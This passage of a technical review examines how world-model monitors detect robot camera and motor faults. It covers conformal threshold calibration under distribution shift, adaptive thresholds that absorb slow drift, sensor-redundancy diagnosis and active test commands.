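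A new colour raised the score much as a change in friction did, even though it does not mean that the camera or the robot is faulty. The experiment does not give a false alarm rate for harmless recolouring, because Ward and colleagues made all four changes to force the policy to fail and counted the altered runs as failures. They warn that their method may raise false alarms after harmless changes, such as a new background colour.

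In their cable-handling experiment, Ward and colleagues set thresholds that should have passed 85% of normal runs, but the actual share ranged from about 65% to 88%, depending on the score. They say this suggests that the calibration and evaluation runs may have come from different distributions, and they expect that the small number of runs is the cause.

The small sample is the more convincing explanation for the mismatch. Both groups were drawn at random from the same 14 normal runs, so conditions did not systematically differ between them. With seven test runs, a single run changes the result by 14 percentage points. The mismatch is therefore better evidence about calibrating on seven runs than about moving a robot to a new setting.

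### The part of the conformal guarantee that fails

The conformal guarantee relies on exchangeability to make the new run's score equally likely to take any position in the ranking, as Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*.

A shift breaks this step. If the lighting adds 1 to the new run's expected score, that run is no longer equally likely to take each position in the ranking. In the bell-curve example, its chance of exceeding all 19 calibration peaks rises from 5% to about 23%, slightly below the earlier 26% because this figure averages over the possible sets of 19 runs. The ranking of the old peaks and the threshold still describe the old conditions correctly, so more calibration runs from those conditions would not help. They would only measure the wrong distribution more precisely.

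Using one peak per run doesn't solve this problem either, because the runs still have to be exchangeable. Ward and colleagues list changes in the environment, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons they may not be.

A new policy can break the guarantee even if the room and robot stay the same. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) requires calibration and test runs to come from the same closed-loop distribution. "Closed-loop" means the robot's commands affect what it sees next, which affects its next commands. A different policy therefore produces different images as well as different commands.

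A threshold may still work after a shift if normal scores happen to stay the same. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports similar score patterns on successful runs of familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and suggests that this is why thresholds transfer well. This result is useful evidence about those tasks, but it does not restore the guarantee.

### AWARE: training on many simulated cranes

Beddow and colleagues used randomised simulation to prepare their AWARE system for differences in dynamics. They first matched a simulator to their real crane, then varied its physical properties around the matched values. Motor strength ranged from 50% to 150%, motor inertia from 10% to 200%, and the mass of the load from 0.1 to 2 kilograms. They trained the world model entirely on this simulated data.

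AWARE predicts the crane's movement and estimates its hidden properties. In simulation the true motor strengths and load are known, so one network encodes them into a latent that the world model uses to make predictions. A second network learns to estimate the same latent from the last 64 states and commands, about 3.2 seconds of operation. Only the second network is needed on the real crane, where nobody knows the true values.

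AWARE uses two anomaly scores. The first compares the world model's recent prediction errors with those from normal reference runs. The second measures how far the estimated physical properties have moved from their values in the reference runs. Both use the Mahalanobis distance, and either score can raise an alarm.

In the real-world test, five people operated the crane over 240 runs. Of these, 80 were normal, 40 had something strike the load or its cable, and 120 had one of three motors running at 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed. Beddow and colleagues recorded each run in two ways. The more accurate recording combined motion capture with motor encoders and the exact joystick position. The other used only cameras, which tracked printed markers, the hanging load and the operator's hands.

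The table shows average precision for AWARE's transformer version and for its strongest competitor, Robotic World Model, which estimates the physical properties directly instead of encoding them.

| Method | Motion capture | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| AWARE, prediction error only | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| AWARE, estimated properties only | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| AWARE, both scores | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Robotic World Model, both scores | 0.90 | 0.61 |

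Prediction error was the better single score when measurements were accurate, but its average precision fell by almost half with camera estimates. The estimated properties were much less sensitive to the noise in the camera estimates, probably because they summarise several seconds of movement. AWARE's combined score was 26% higher than the competitor's with cameras only, compared with 3% higher with motion capture.

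The two scores also detected different anomalies. The estimated properties worked best for motors at 75% and 50% speed, which fell within the simulated range. They became less reliable at 25% and 0%, although a stopped motor is a more serious fault. Prediction error detected more runs as the motor got weaker, and it was much better than the estimated properties at detecting collisions. Beddow and colleagues could also identify the impaired motor from the estimated properties in 88% of cases with cameras only and 93.3% with motion capture.

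Results from AWARE confirm that a world model can adapt too well for monitoring. A model that knows a motor is weak can predict the weak movement, which removes the error that would have revealed the problem. AWARE calculates prediction error using the crane's normal properties instead of its current estimated ones. In the recurrent version, switching to the current estimates lowered the average precision of prediction error from 0.90 to 0.81 with motion capture and from 0.59 to 0.50 with cameras.

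AWARE provides little direct evidence about camera faults. It predicts joint positions and velocities that other software estimates from camera images, rather than the images themselves, and Beddow and colleagues excluded runs with perception failures. Their simulated sensor noise also included repeated readings. This makes the model more tolerant of brief interruptions, but it might also lead the model to treat a short camera freeze as normal, a possibility they did not test.

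The results also do not give the false alarm rate that a user should expect. Average precision is calculated across all thresholds, and the researchers used labelled anomalies to choose the thresholds for their other measure, the F1 score. They acknowledge that a harmless change, such as a mobile robot moving onto different terrain, could cause false alarms because the reference runs depend on fixed operating conditions.

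### Broader training data

Collecting normal data from more tasks can make a world model more accurate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced Sirius-Fleet, an early system for monitoring many robots on many tasks, in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*. They compared a model trained on many simulated tasks with models trained on one task each. On the five tasks with reported figures, the multi-task model's squared latent error was 24% to 63% lower. Their model predicted future latents from past images without using the commands.

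Lower error on normal runs should mean fewer false alarms, but it improves detection only if the gap between normal and faulty runs grows relative to the normal variation. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) trained small, medium and large world models for simulated walking robots. For one robot, the largest model's normal error was 43% lower than the smallest model's, but both detected a gradual sensor drift at about the same point. Hong's main detector measured errors relative to their normal variation, and a more accurate model reduced both the errors and the variation. The experiment varied only model size, but the same effect could limit the benefit of broader training data.

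### Checking whether the model is on familiar ground

A separate novelty check can indicate when a world model's predictions are unreliable. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) added one to the world model DINO-WM. They trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the latents of the images DINO-WM was trained on. If the autoencoder reconstructs a latent badly, that latent is probably unlike the training data.

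The planner used the check to choose movements, not to raise fault alarms. When evaluating a series of movements, it added a penalty for each predicted latent that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, which steered the robot towards situations like those in the training data. In simulations of granular material, rope and cloth, this reduced the final distance from the goal by an average of 7%, 27% and 42%, respectively. Each average covers only five scenes and uses the penalty strength that worked best for that material. With half the best strength, the result for granular material was 8% worse than with no penalty.

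A monitor could apply the same check to the real camera's latents before comparing them with predictions. The result would be useful as extra information, but an unfamiliar image is a poor reason to turn off the alarm. A monitor that ignored prediction errors on unfamiliar images would raise fewer false alarms about new wallpaper, but it would also miss blood on the lens. The check wouldn't catch a frozen frame either, because the image would look familiar.

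Jadhav and colleagues' results also suggest caution about novelty scores. The one they tested measures how far a policy's internal signals are from those in earlier successful runs. On one of five simulated test suites, it ranked failures better than every other method in their main comparison, with an AUC of 0.805. On two others, it did worse than a monitor trained once and never updated.

### Recalibrating the threshold

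The simplest response to a shift is to collect new successful runs and calculate a new threshold. In the bell-curve example, the threshold would move from 11.64 to 12.64 after the lighting change, and the false alarm rate would return to 5%. The monitor would still catch 80% of faulty runs if the lighting raised their scores as much as those of successful runs, but only 44% if their mean peak stayed at 12.5.

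Recalibration moves the threshold but leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If faulty runs no longer score above normal ones, no threshold can separate them. Jadhav and colleagues found this problem in recordings of real robot arms. After the task and policy changed, the average AUC of the monitor they never updated fell from 0.62 to 0.536, close to guessing. Their monitor predicts task failures from a policy's internal signals rather than by comparing camera images, but the limit on recalibration applies to any score.

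Engineers can sometimes reuse old calibration runs by giving them different weights. Suppose 10% of the calibration runs took place at night, but half of the robot's work now does. Each night run should then count 5 times and each daytime run about 0.56 times. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) describes this approach for covariate shift, where the mix of conditions changes but the outcomes to expect in each condition stay the same. The approach requires some nighttime calibration runs and a good estimate of how often each condition now occurs. It would not correct for a worn gripper that changes the scores in both day and night runs.

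### Thresholds that keep adapting

Gibbs and Candès developed adaptive conformal inference for data whose distribution keeps changing. Instead of holding the target error rate fixed, the method adjusts it after each result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the long-run target, αₜ is the rate currently used to set the threshold, and err is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. For a monitor, an error would be a false alarm. With a target of 5% and a step size γ of 0.005, a false alarm lowers αₜ by 0.00475, which raises the threshold. A normal run without an alarm raises αₜ by 0.00025, so 19 such runs offset one false alarm.

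This keeps the long-run error rate near the target however conditions change. But with these settings, the difference between the actual and target rates is at most 191/T after T runs, so it takes 19,100 runs to guarantee a difference of no more than one percentage point. A larger step size reduces this number but makes the threshold less stable. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on financial and other data, not on robots.

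Jadhav and colleagues adapted the idea to robot failures by changing the threshold only after successful runs:

τ ← τ + η(1[M > τ] − α)

M is the run's peak score, τ is the threshold, and the bracket equals 1 if the run triggered an alarm. The target was 10% and the step size η was 0.05, so a false alarm raised the threshold by 0.045 and a successful run without an alarm lowered it by 0.005. In simulations with changed lighting, object colours, camera position and wear, the overall false alarm rate was 8.2–8.9%. It rose to 19–37% when the lighting and the objects changed together.

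The threshold is updated only after successful runs so that correct alarms don't raise it. When Jadhav and colleagues updated it after every run in one set of simulations, the false alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29.4% of failures, compared with 94.1% under the original rule. However, if a camera fault triggers an alarm and the robot still finishes the task, the original rule counts the alarm as false and makes the next one less likely.

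Other robot monitors adapt more than the threshold. Jadhav and colleagues describe AdaptNC, which also uses a store of recent data to adjust the nonconformity score. They cite a method by Lin and colleagues that predicts safety violations from forecast paths, retrains the predictor as new data arrive, and adapts its conformal threshold.

### Continuing to train after deployment

Sirius-Fleet kept its world model fixed but retrained its failure detectors after each round of deployment. During the first round, people supervised every run and took over when necessary. The moments before each takeover became examples of failure. In later rounds, people watched only when the monitor alerted them. The system also loosened its threshold for unfamiliar situations on tasks where people intervened less often.

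Over three rounds, the robots' success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on real arms. With human help, it was above 95%. These figures measure the policy, the monitor and the human operators together, so they don't isolate the effect of retraining the monitor. If the monitor misses a failure and nobody is watching, nobody intervenes. The threshold rule may then treat the low intervention rate as good performance and loosen the threshold further.

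After each run, Jadhav and colleagues retrain only the last layer of their monitor, fitting it to the recorded successes and failures while keeping it close to its original values. They tested this on 434 recorded runs from four vision-language-action models, switching to a new task and policy version without giving the monitor any signal of the change. The table shows the average AUC after the switch.

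| Monitor | AUC after the switch |
|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.536 |
| Restarted at the moment of the switch | 0.613 |
| Retrained on all past runs every 20 runs | 0.625 |
| Last layer updated after every run | 0.656 |

The improvement took time. In the first ten runs after a switch, the updated monitor and the fixed one both had an AUC of 0.53. By runs 21 to 30, the updated monitor had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the fixed one. Updating was slightly harmful on the original task, where nothing had changed. There, the updated monitor scored 0.56 and the fixed one scored 0.62.

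This method requires knowing whether every run succeeded, but if a robot is stopped after an alarm, no one can tell how the run would have ended. The labels also record only task success, so they don't show whether the camera was working properly. One of the simulated test suites included sensor noise as a condition the monitor should tolerate while predicting failures. A monitor trained this way learns to ignore sensor problems that don't prevent the robot from succeeding, which may be the wrong goal for a camera check.

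### When a slow fault becomes normal

An adaptive monitor adjusts to rising scores whether they come from changing seasons or from dust building up on the lens, because it cannot distinguish the two. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) quantifies this drawback for a threshold that rises after every alarm and falls otherwise. This is the same kind of update that Jadhav and colleagues use, but applied at every step.

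Suppose the target alarm rate is 10%, the step size is 0.05, and normal scores have a standard deviation of 1. If a fault suddenly raises every score by 3, it produces 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 extra alarms. By then the threshold has also risen by 3, so the alarm rate returns to 10% even though the fault is still there.

A gradual fault is harder to notice. If it raises the score by 0.001 per step, the alarm rate settles at

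0.10 + 0.001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.12

and stays at 12% for as long as the fault keeps growing. After 8,000 steps the score has risen by 8 standard deviations, an enormous change, but the alarm rate is still only two percentage points above the target. The rate depends on the speed of the fault and not on its size.

Atarmla also proves a limit that applies to every detection method. Suppose a monitor must tolerate any harmless drift in the score of up to 1 unit per day, upwards or downwards. If a fault adds 2 units per day while conditions lower the score by 1, the score rises by 1 unit per day. This looks identical to a harmless drift that the monitor must tolerate, so it cannot detect the fault more often than it raises false alarms. The limit applies to the worst case. A monitor may do better if it has a second source of information, or if conditions rarely lower the score that fast and the monitor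 is designed to use that fact.

The alarm rate can reveal some slow faults. An adaptive threshold keeps the rate unusually steady, because each alarm makes the next one less likely. Over 800 steps in Atarmla's simulation, the rate had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.06 if the alarms had been independent. When a drift raised the alarm rate by 1.2 points, a second detector that used the 0.4-point figure caught it in all 40 simulations, while one that assumed independent alarms caught it in none. Neither raised a false alarm in the simulations without a drift.

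Detectors can miss slow drift even with adaptation turned off. Hong gradually altered the velocity readings of four simulated walking robots and tested detectors that compared prediction errors with a fixed baseline. The tests used numerical sensor readings instead of camera images. The detectors almost never responded to drift below a certain speed, but almost always responded to drift slightly above it. This is probably because the model predicts each reading from the previous one, which already contains nearly the same drift.

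Hong also reports that every detector missed a drift that repeatedly rose and fell, and attributes this to the positive and negative changes cancelling out. That explanation is doubtful because the prediction error is squared, so changes in either direction should increase it. The detectors may have missed this drift because it was much smaller than the steady drift. It never exceeded its intensity setting, whereas the steady drift could grow to 700 times its setting over the 700 steps of a test.

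One unstable robot fell because of the drift before any detector could respond. At one drift intensity, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. A monitor that averages over a longer period to find slow faults would respond even later.

Engineers who use an adaptive monitor can keep the original model and threshold running beside it. In Atarmla's calculation, the adaptive threshold eventually rises by as much as the fault raised the scores, so engineers can see the slow change in a record of the threshold, though not in the alarm rate. They cannot tell from this record what caused the change, but the robot could test the camera separately by filming the same well-lit pattern each time it returns to its charger and comparing the score with a fixed limit.

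## Can the check tell a faulty camera from a faulty motor or an unfamiliar scene?

A robot away from its charger usually has no test pattern to film, so it has to work out the cause of an alarm from its own sensors. If the robot is told to turn at 10 degrees per second, a frozen camera and a stalled motor both produce a still image, so comparing that image with the predicted one can't show which part failed, even if the world model is perfect.

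Extra sensors don't help tell faults apart if the monitor combines all their errors into one score. Suppose a robot should be turning at 10 degrees per second and measures its turning rate with its camera, a wheel encoder and a gyroscope (a sensor that measures rotation). If the camera freezes, the three errors are −10, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 100. If a weak motor turns the robot at only 4.2 degrees per second, all three errors are about −5.8, and their squares also add up to about 100. The monitor can't distinguish the two faults by this score, even though their patterns of error are different.

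*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) describes each motor or sensor fault by the directions in which that fault would move the measurements. To test for one fault, the method works out which directions all the other faults could produce. Any error outside those directions is evidence for the fault being tested.

### Which extra sensor helps

The table shows the turning rate, in degrees per second, that each sensor would indicate after the command to turn at 10.

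| What has happened | Camera | Wheel encoder | Gyroscope | Second camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Camera frozen | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Motor stalled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels spinning on a slippery floor | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera frozen, gyroscope stuck at zero | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both cameras frozen by a shared fault | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A wheel encoder can distinguish a frozen camera from a stalled motor, but it measures the wheels' rotation, not the robot's movement. If the wheels spin without moving the robot, a monitor that uses only the encoder and the camera will wrongly report a camera fault. A gyroscope avoids this mistake during turns, but it reads zero whenever the robot drives in a straight line. An accelerometer is not much help there either because, apart from vibration, it reads the same at a steady speed as at rest. A second camera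 works for both turns and straight lines, though one fault could affect both cameras if they share a cable or a computer.

If the extra sensor fails too, the diagnosis can be wrong. Without the second camera, a frozen camera and a stuck gyroscope together look exactly like spinning wheels. This matters more when the two faults share a cause. Suppose the camera freezes in one run in 1,000, the gyroscope sticks in one in 10,000, and the wheels spin in one in 1,000. If the sensor faults are independent, they would coincide in one run in 10 million, so spinning wheels would be 10,000 times as likely. If a loose connector disables both sensors in one run in 10,000, spinning wheels are only about 10 times as likely.

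Sensors that fail together can also make a system reject one that works. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. Water had frozen inside two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the airflow. The two gave matching readings, so the aircraft's computers rejected the correct reading from the third. The crew were testing the stall protection at a dangerously low altitude and did not know it wasn't working.

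Testing the motors without the camera can also narrow down the cause. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains a network to recognise motor faults from a walking robot's recent body-sensor readings, because a single reading is not always enough. The network in *FT-WBC* (2026) estimates the probability of a fault in each of 12 leg joints. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) looks for changes in the learned effect of each motor or other actuator. AWARE, the crane monitor, used only cameras and identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases. If a camera-free check finds the motors healthy, an unchanging image is stronger evidence of a camera fault.

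An unfamiliar scene is harder to distinguish from a camera fault. When a robot turns correctly past a crowd unlike anything in its training data, the encoder and gyroscope readings match the command and only the camera prediction error is large, just as when the camera is broken. A second camera with an overlapping view would help separate the two cases, because both cameras would show the crowd, while dirt on one lens would affect only that camera's image.

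The kind of camera error is another clue, as two flights of the Ingenuity helicopter show. On its sixth flight, wrong timestamps made the software look for surface features in the wrong places. On its last flight, in January 2024, the most likely problem was the ground. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter was above smooth sand ripples, and about 20 seconds after takeoff its software could not find enough features to track. It landed with too much sideways speed, and all four rotor blades broke. A count of tracked features could help distinguish these cases, but the size of the navigation error alone could not.

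### Leaving out one sensor at a time

In satellite navigation, identifying a faulty measurement takes more measurements than detecting a fault. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and the error in its clock. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2009), it needs five to detect a fault and six to exclude the faulty satellite.

With five satellites, the measurements may disagree, but there is no way to tell which satellite is faulty, because leaving out any one leaves four measurements, which can always be made to fit the four unknowns. With six, leaving out one leaves five measurements, which agree only if the faulty satellite is the one left out.

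A turning rate is a single unknown, so two sensors are enough to detect a fault, but a third is needed to identify which sensor is faulty. If the camera indicates 0 and the gyroscope and encoder both indicate 10, the remaining readings agree only when the camera is left out. This identifies the camera as faulty, assuming that only one sensor is wrong. If two could be wrong, the check would have to leave out two at a time, and there would be no other reading to compare with the third.

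*Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) describes a related method that calculates a separate residual for each fault that is insensitive to the other faults. For the turning robot, the camera reading minus the gyroscope reading stays near zero when the motor stalls, because neither sensor detects movement. The gyroscope reading minus the command stays near zero when the camera freezes. A fault in the gyroscope would affect both differences.

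Guo and colleagues' software can often identify the faulty sensors even when two out of three are wrong, because it also checks whether the robot could have moved as a sensor indicates. It works out which wheel speeds would explain the trusted sensor's reading, then uses them to predict the movement again. If the trusted sensor is faulty, the new prediction may still not match that sensor's reading. For example, no wheel speeds can explain a position reading that jumps sideways, because a two-wheeled robot cannot roll sideways.

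In a test with a jammed wheel, the software reported a motor problem after 0.76 seconds. It also named the right sensors in all three scenarios in which two sensors were wrong. When one sensor's position readings were shifted by 7 centimetres, it estimated the shift at 6.9 centimetres.

A frozen camera would be harder for this method to diagnose, because a stalled motor would produce the same still image. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with attackers who make one fault look like another. Their software should still raise an alarm as long as one sensor works, but it may identify the wrong part as faulty.

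### Choosing sensors by surprise

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer and colleagues use a world model's Bayesian surprise to decide which sensors to leave out. At each time step, the software goes through four steps:

1. It blanks out every input except one and calculates the surprise, then repeats this for each input.
2. It ranks the inputs from most to least surprising.
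3. It starts again with all the inputs and blanks them out one after another, beginning with the most surprising, and recalculates the surprise each time.
4. It chooses the robot's next command using the latent that produced the least surprise.

In the driving simulator CARLA, the agent has seven inputs, so the procedure takes 14 calculations instead of the 128 needed to try every combination. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that the procedure usually performed about as well as trying every combination.

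The tests covered a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road, with up to five failed sensors. The faults were random pixel noise, glare that turned the whole frame white, jitter in brightness or contrast, and a delay that repeated old frames for several steps. As more sensors failed, the ordinary agent's reward often fell to around zero or below. The agent that selected its sensors generally kept the highest reward. With random noise, which it had not seen in training, it did about as well as an agent trained on that noise.

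Delays reduced every method's reward, and the selection method did worse as delays became more severe. This result is the most relevant to a camera freeze and suggests that stale frames are harder to handle than obviously damaged ones.

In Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks, the agent had three overlapping camera views. Zollicoffer and colleagues corrupted one view at a time with noise, jitter, glare or a partial covering. Sensor selection again gave the most robust performance, and the agent earned a competitive reward relative to its safety violations.

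At least one sensor always worked in these experiments, which may make the problem easier than on a real vehicle. Four of the seven CARLA inputs are top-down pictures that the simulator draws directly, at different levels of detail. A real car would have to produce such pictures from its own sensors, so one broken camera could corrupt several inputs at once.

The selection rule favours sensors that agree with the prediction, but those sensors aren't always right. If the motor stalls, every working sensor that shows the car standing still will disagree with the prediction, while a collision detector that registers nothing will not. The software may therefore blank out a working camera and keep the collision detector. A pedestrian who steps into the road could cause the same mistake. The rule helps to find a faulty sensor when the motors are working, but it can't establish that they are. Engineers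 can limit the effects of such mistakes by specifying sensors that must stay in use.

A smaller experiment tested unfamiliar scenes in the game Crafter, where the agent received six representations of its surroundings, including a colour picture and a map of dangers. When the grass turned yellow, which mainly affected the picture, blanking out inputs one after another seemed to work best. When harmless-looking creatures became dangerous, which affected many inputs, relying on a single input seemed better. How widely the surprise spreads across inputs is therefore a clue to the cause, but not proof, because a scene change concentrated in one input, such as yellow grass, could easily look like a camera fault.

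### Success, known failure or anomaly

A monitor can compare a run with recordings of known problems instead of comparing sensors. Ho and colleagues used a robot that inspected gauges with a camera, and trained one model on successful inspections and another on failed ones. The failures included gauges that were partly hidden, out of view or at too wide an angle. Each model has its own conformal threshold, and a video matches a model if the video's highest score under that model stays below the threshold.

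| Success model | Failure model | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | Success |
| Rejects | Accepts | Known failure |
| Rejects | Rejects | Anomaly |
| Accepts | Accepts | None defined |

They used 14 videos of each kind for training, 6 of each for validation, and 45 successes and 37 failures to set the thresholds. The videos averaged about 10 seconds. The next table shows how many test videos the monitor classified correctly using latent prediction error, with thresholds at the 90th, 95th and 100th percentiles of the calibration scores.

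| True class | Test videos | Correct at 90% | Correct at 95% | Correct at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 45 | 41 | 34 | 4 |
| Known failure | 37 | 34 | 33 | 0 |
| Anomaly | 53 | 48 | 41 | 0 |

A higher threshold should make the success model reject fewer successful videos. At the 95th percentile, it should reject only about two of the 45, but the monitor got 11 wrong. This is probably because the failure model's threshold had also risen, so both models accepted many of the same videos. At the 100th percentile, both models seem to have accepted almost all of them.

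Ho and colleagues chose the 90th percentile because it worked best on the test videos, so accuracy on new videos may be somewhat lower than 91%. Another score, the Mahalanobis distance, identified every anomaly, but they distrust it because it tended to overfit the calibration videos. Its accuracy on successes and failures is also suspicious because it was exactly 90%, 95% and 100% at the three thresholds, and 90% of 37 or 45 videos is not a whole number.

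The three classes do not correspond to a faulty camera, a faulty motor and an unfamiliar scene. Shadows, glare and blur all count as anomalies, so a dirty lens would probably fall into the same class as bright sunlight. Because the monitor does not use the robot's commands, it would probably report a success if the camera froze on a clear, centred image of a gauge. The robot could then report an old reading as a new one.

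The classes are more useful for choosing what to do next. After a success, a four-legged Spot robot waited for the command to move to the next gauge. After a known failure, it recorded the gauge to return to later. If the image was blurry because the gauge was far away, the robot zoomed in and ran the check again. Zooming can also help with diagnosis, because a smear on the lens would probably remain even when the gauge looked larger in the picture.

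In the recorded videos, latent prediction error at the 95th percentile led to a classification an average of 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer could make one. On the real robot, each classification took about three minutes, mostly because the models ran on a remote computer. That delay is acceptable for reading gauges but far too long for a moving vehicle.

### What the robot should do after an alarm

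Stopping is often the safest response when the cause is unknown, because it does not require a diagnosis. This works for a robot arm above a table or a slow machine in an empty corridor, but a flying helicopter cannot simply stop, and a stopped car can be a hazard.

Many systems stop and ask for help. The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars are generally programmed to stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure. This caused delays in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, sometimes asking a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. A surge of these requests caused a backlog that added to the congestion. The outage also affected mobile phone networks, and Axios' *Power outage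 shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency services in a disaster.

The cars' cameras were not at fault, but camera alarms could arrive in a similar surge, because fog or a flawed software update can affect a whole fleet at once. If 200 robots each raise an alarm within ten minutes and each alarm takes a person two minutes to check, 40 people have to be on duty to keep up.

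Ignoring a sensor lets a robot continue if the diagnosis is right and the remaining sensors are good enough. Ingenuity's sixth flight ended safely partly because its software always stopped using camera images in the last part of the descent. NASA designed it this way to keep the motion estimates smooth near the ground. Once the helicopter ignored the mistimed images, it stopped swinging and landed level.

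It could not have flown that way for long. Without the camera, the software has to estimate speed and position by adding up measured accelerations, so small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared becomes a position error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 10 metres after 20.

Ignoring the camera is also the wrong response to a stalled motor, because the unchanging image is accurate and is evidence that the robot has stopped moving.

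### Acting on predicted images

A robot with only one camera can use its world model to fill in for missing images. The policy acts on the predicted latent, and the model uses that prediction and the next command to make another prediction. No real image corrects the result, so errors build up. If every step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by g, the total after n steps is

Eₙ = ε (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

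or simply nε when g is 1. Suppose the model misplaces the scene by 0.1 pixels per frame at 30 frames per second. If errors only add up, the prediction is off by 3 pixels after one second and 6 after two. If each existing error also grows by 5% per frame, the prediction is off by 6.6 pixels after one second and 35 after two.

Even a very accurate model cannot predict a person who walks into the robot's path after the last good image. If a motor has stalled, the predicted images will show the robot completing a movement it never made.

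In their single-sensor experiments, Zollicoffer and colleagues tested software that first checks how well the model reconstructs an image without using its memory. An image fails if its reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above the average for normal images. The software then tries to clean up the image and checks it again. If the image still fails, the agent acts on the model's prediction instead. When a good image arrives, the software resets the model's memory to match it, because the predicted state may have drifted.

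On CARLA's four-lane road, this method earned a higher reward than an ordinary world model, a standard image filter and a world model designed to suppress noise. Increasing the share of corrupted frames generally did more harm than making the corruption stronger. This fits the idea that errors accumulate between good images, but the agent with the ordinary world model showed the same pattern even though it never switches to predictions.

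Other methods tested for deciding which images to reject included Bayesian surprise and a classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without random pixel noise. The table shows the average reward with 75% of frames corrupted.

| Rejection rule | Random noise | Partial covering | Colour distortion | Jitter | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 572 | 484 | −188 | −466 | −578 |
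| Bayesian surprise | 242 | 276 | 106 | 72 | 100 |

The classifier worked well on the noise it had been trained to recognise and on covered images, but badly on the other faults. Surprise gave lower rewards than the classifier for noise and covered images, but its average reward was never negative for any fault at this level of corruption. The results varied widely, and for surprise the standard deviation was larger than the average reward for every fault.

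A robot can blend the image and the prediction rather than rely on only one. When Zollicoffer and colleagues did this, the average reward was higher than with a ready-made image-cleaning network in 9 of 10 comparisons, though the results again varied widely.

In a further test on Cosmos, using a video of a robot pouring a drink with 75% of the input corrupted, rejecting bad frames raised a video-quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. The score measures how good the generated video looks, so it does not show whether a robot could safely act on it.

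None of these single-sensor tests included delayed or frozen frames, and they provide little evidence about a camera that fails permanently. When bad frames occur at random, they come in runs that average four frames if 75% of frames are bad and eight if 87.5% are. The model therefore often receives a good frame that it can use to correct itself. If the camera fails completely, no good frames arrive, so the robot can use predicted images only for the short time it needs to slow down and stop.

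## Which faults leave little or no prediction error?

A frozen camera is hard to detect while the robot is stopped. If nothing in front of the robot moves, a frozen camera and a working one produce the same image. The prediction is right in both cases, so the error stays near zero however good the model is.

### A still robot in a still scene

If a working camera and a faulty one produce the same images after the same commands, no method that uses only images and commands can distinguish them, with or without a world model. Every alarm rule receives the same input from both cameras, so it raises an alarm equally often for each, and its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

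A check for repeated frames can partly get around the limit, because electronic noise makes a working camera's images differ slightly from frame to frame. But an encoder may discard that noise, and video compression can remove it before the images reach the monitor.

The frozen camera does no harm while the robot waits. But a person may walk up in the meantime, and the robot will then start moving while its camera still shows an empty room.

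Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, measure how well a series of commands separates the possible faults:

λ = minₘ (1/N) Σ E[(ŷ − ŷₘ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (ŷ − ŷₘ)]

Here ŷ is the sensor reading expected under the true fault, ŷₘ is the reading expected under another candidate fault m, and S is the uncertainty in that reading. E is an average over random noise, and the sum covers N time steps. If λ is zero, at least one wrong candidate predicts the same readings as the true fault. In the paper's example, a machine moves along two axes, and its second motor may have half its normal strength. Commands that use only the first axis give no information about the second motor, however long the machine runs.

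The remedy is to issue a command for which the explanations predict different readings. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) calls this active fault diagnosis, in which a system uses a test signal solely to detect faults. A half-degree turn should shift the scene by about 5.3 pixels for the 640-pixel camera in the turning example, while a frozen camera would show no shift. If the monitor measures shifts to within half a pixel, the expected shift is about ten times the noise. For this test to work, the scene needs some texture, and a camera fixed to the wall needs part of the robot in view.

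When there are several candidate faults, Kong and colleagues choose the command with the largest geometric mean of the separations between pairs of faults. Suppose one command separates three pairs by 100, 100 and 0, and another separates each pair by 20. The first has the higher ordinary average, but its geometric mean is zero because it leaves one pair indistinguishable, so the second would be chosen.

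They tested the method on a simulated Mars satellite that could lose turning force around any of three axes. With ordinary steering commands, diagnosis failed more than 45% of the time, even when it used many past readings. Test commands quickly reduced the failure rate. In one trial, these commands were so weak and brief that the satellite's orientation followed much the same path as usual. Halving the permitted command strength made diagnosis worse. All the faults affected the satellite's movement, not its sensors, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't show how well a camera test would work.

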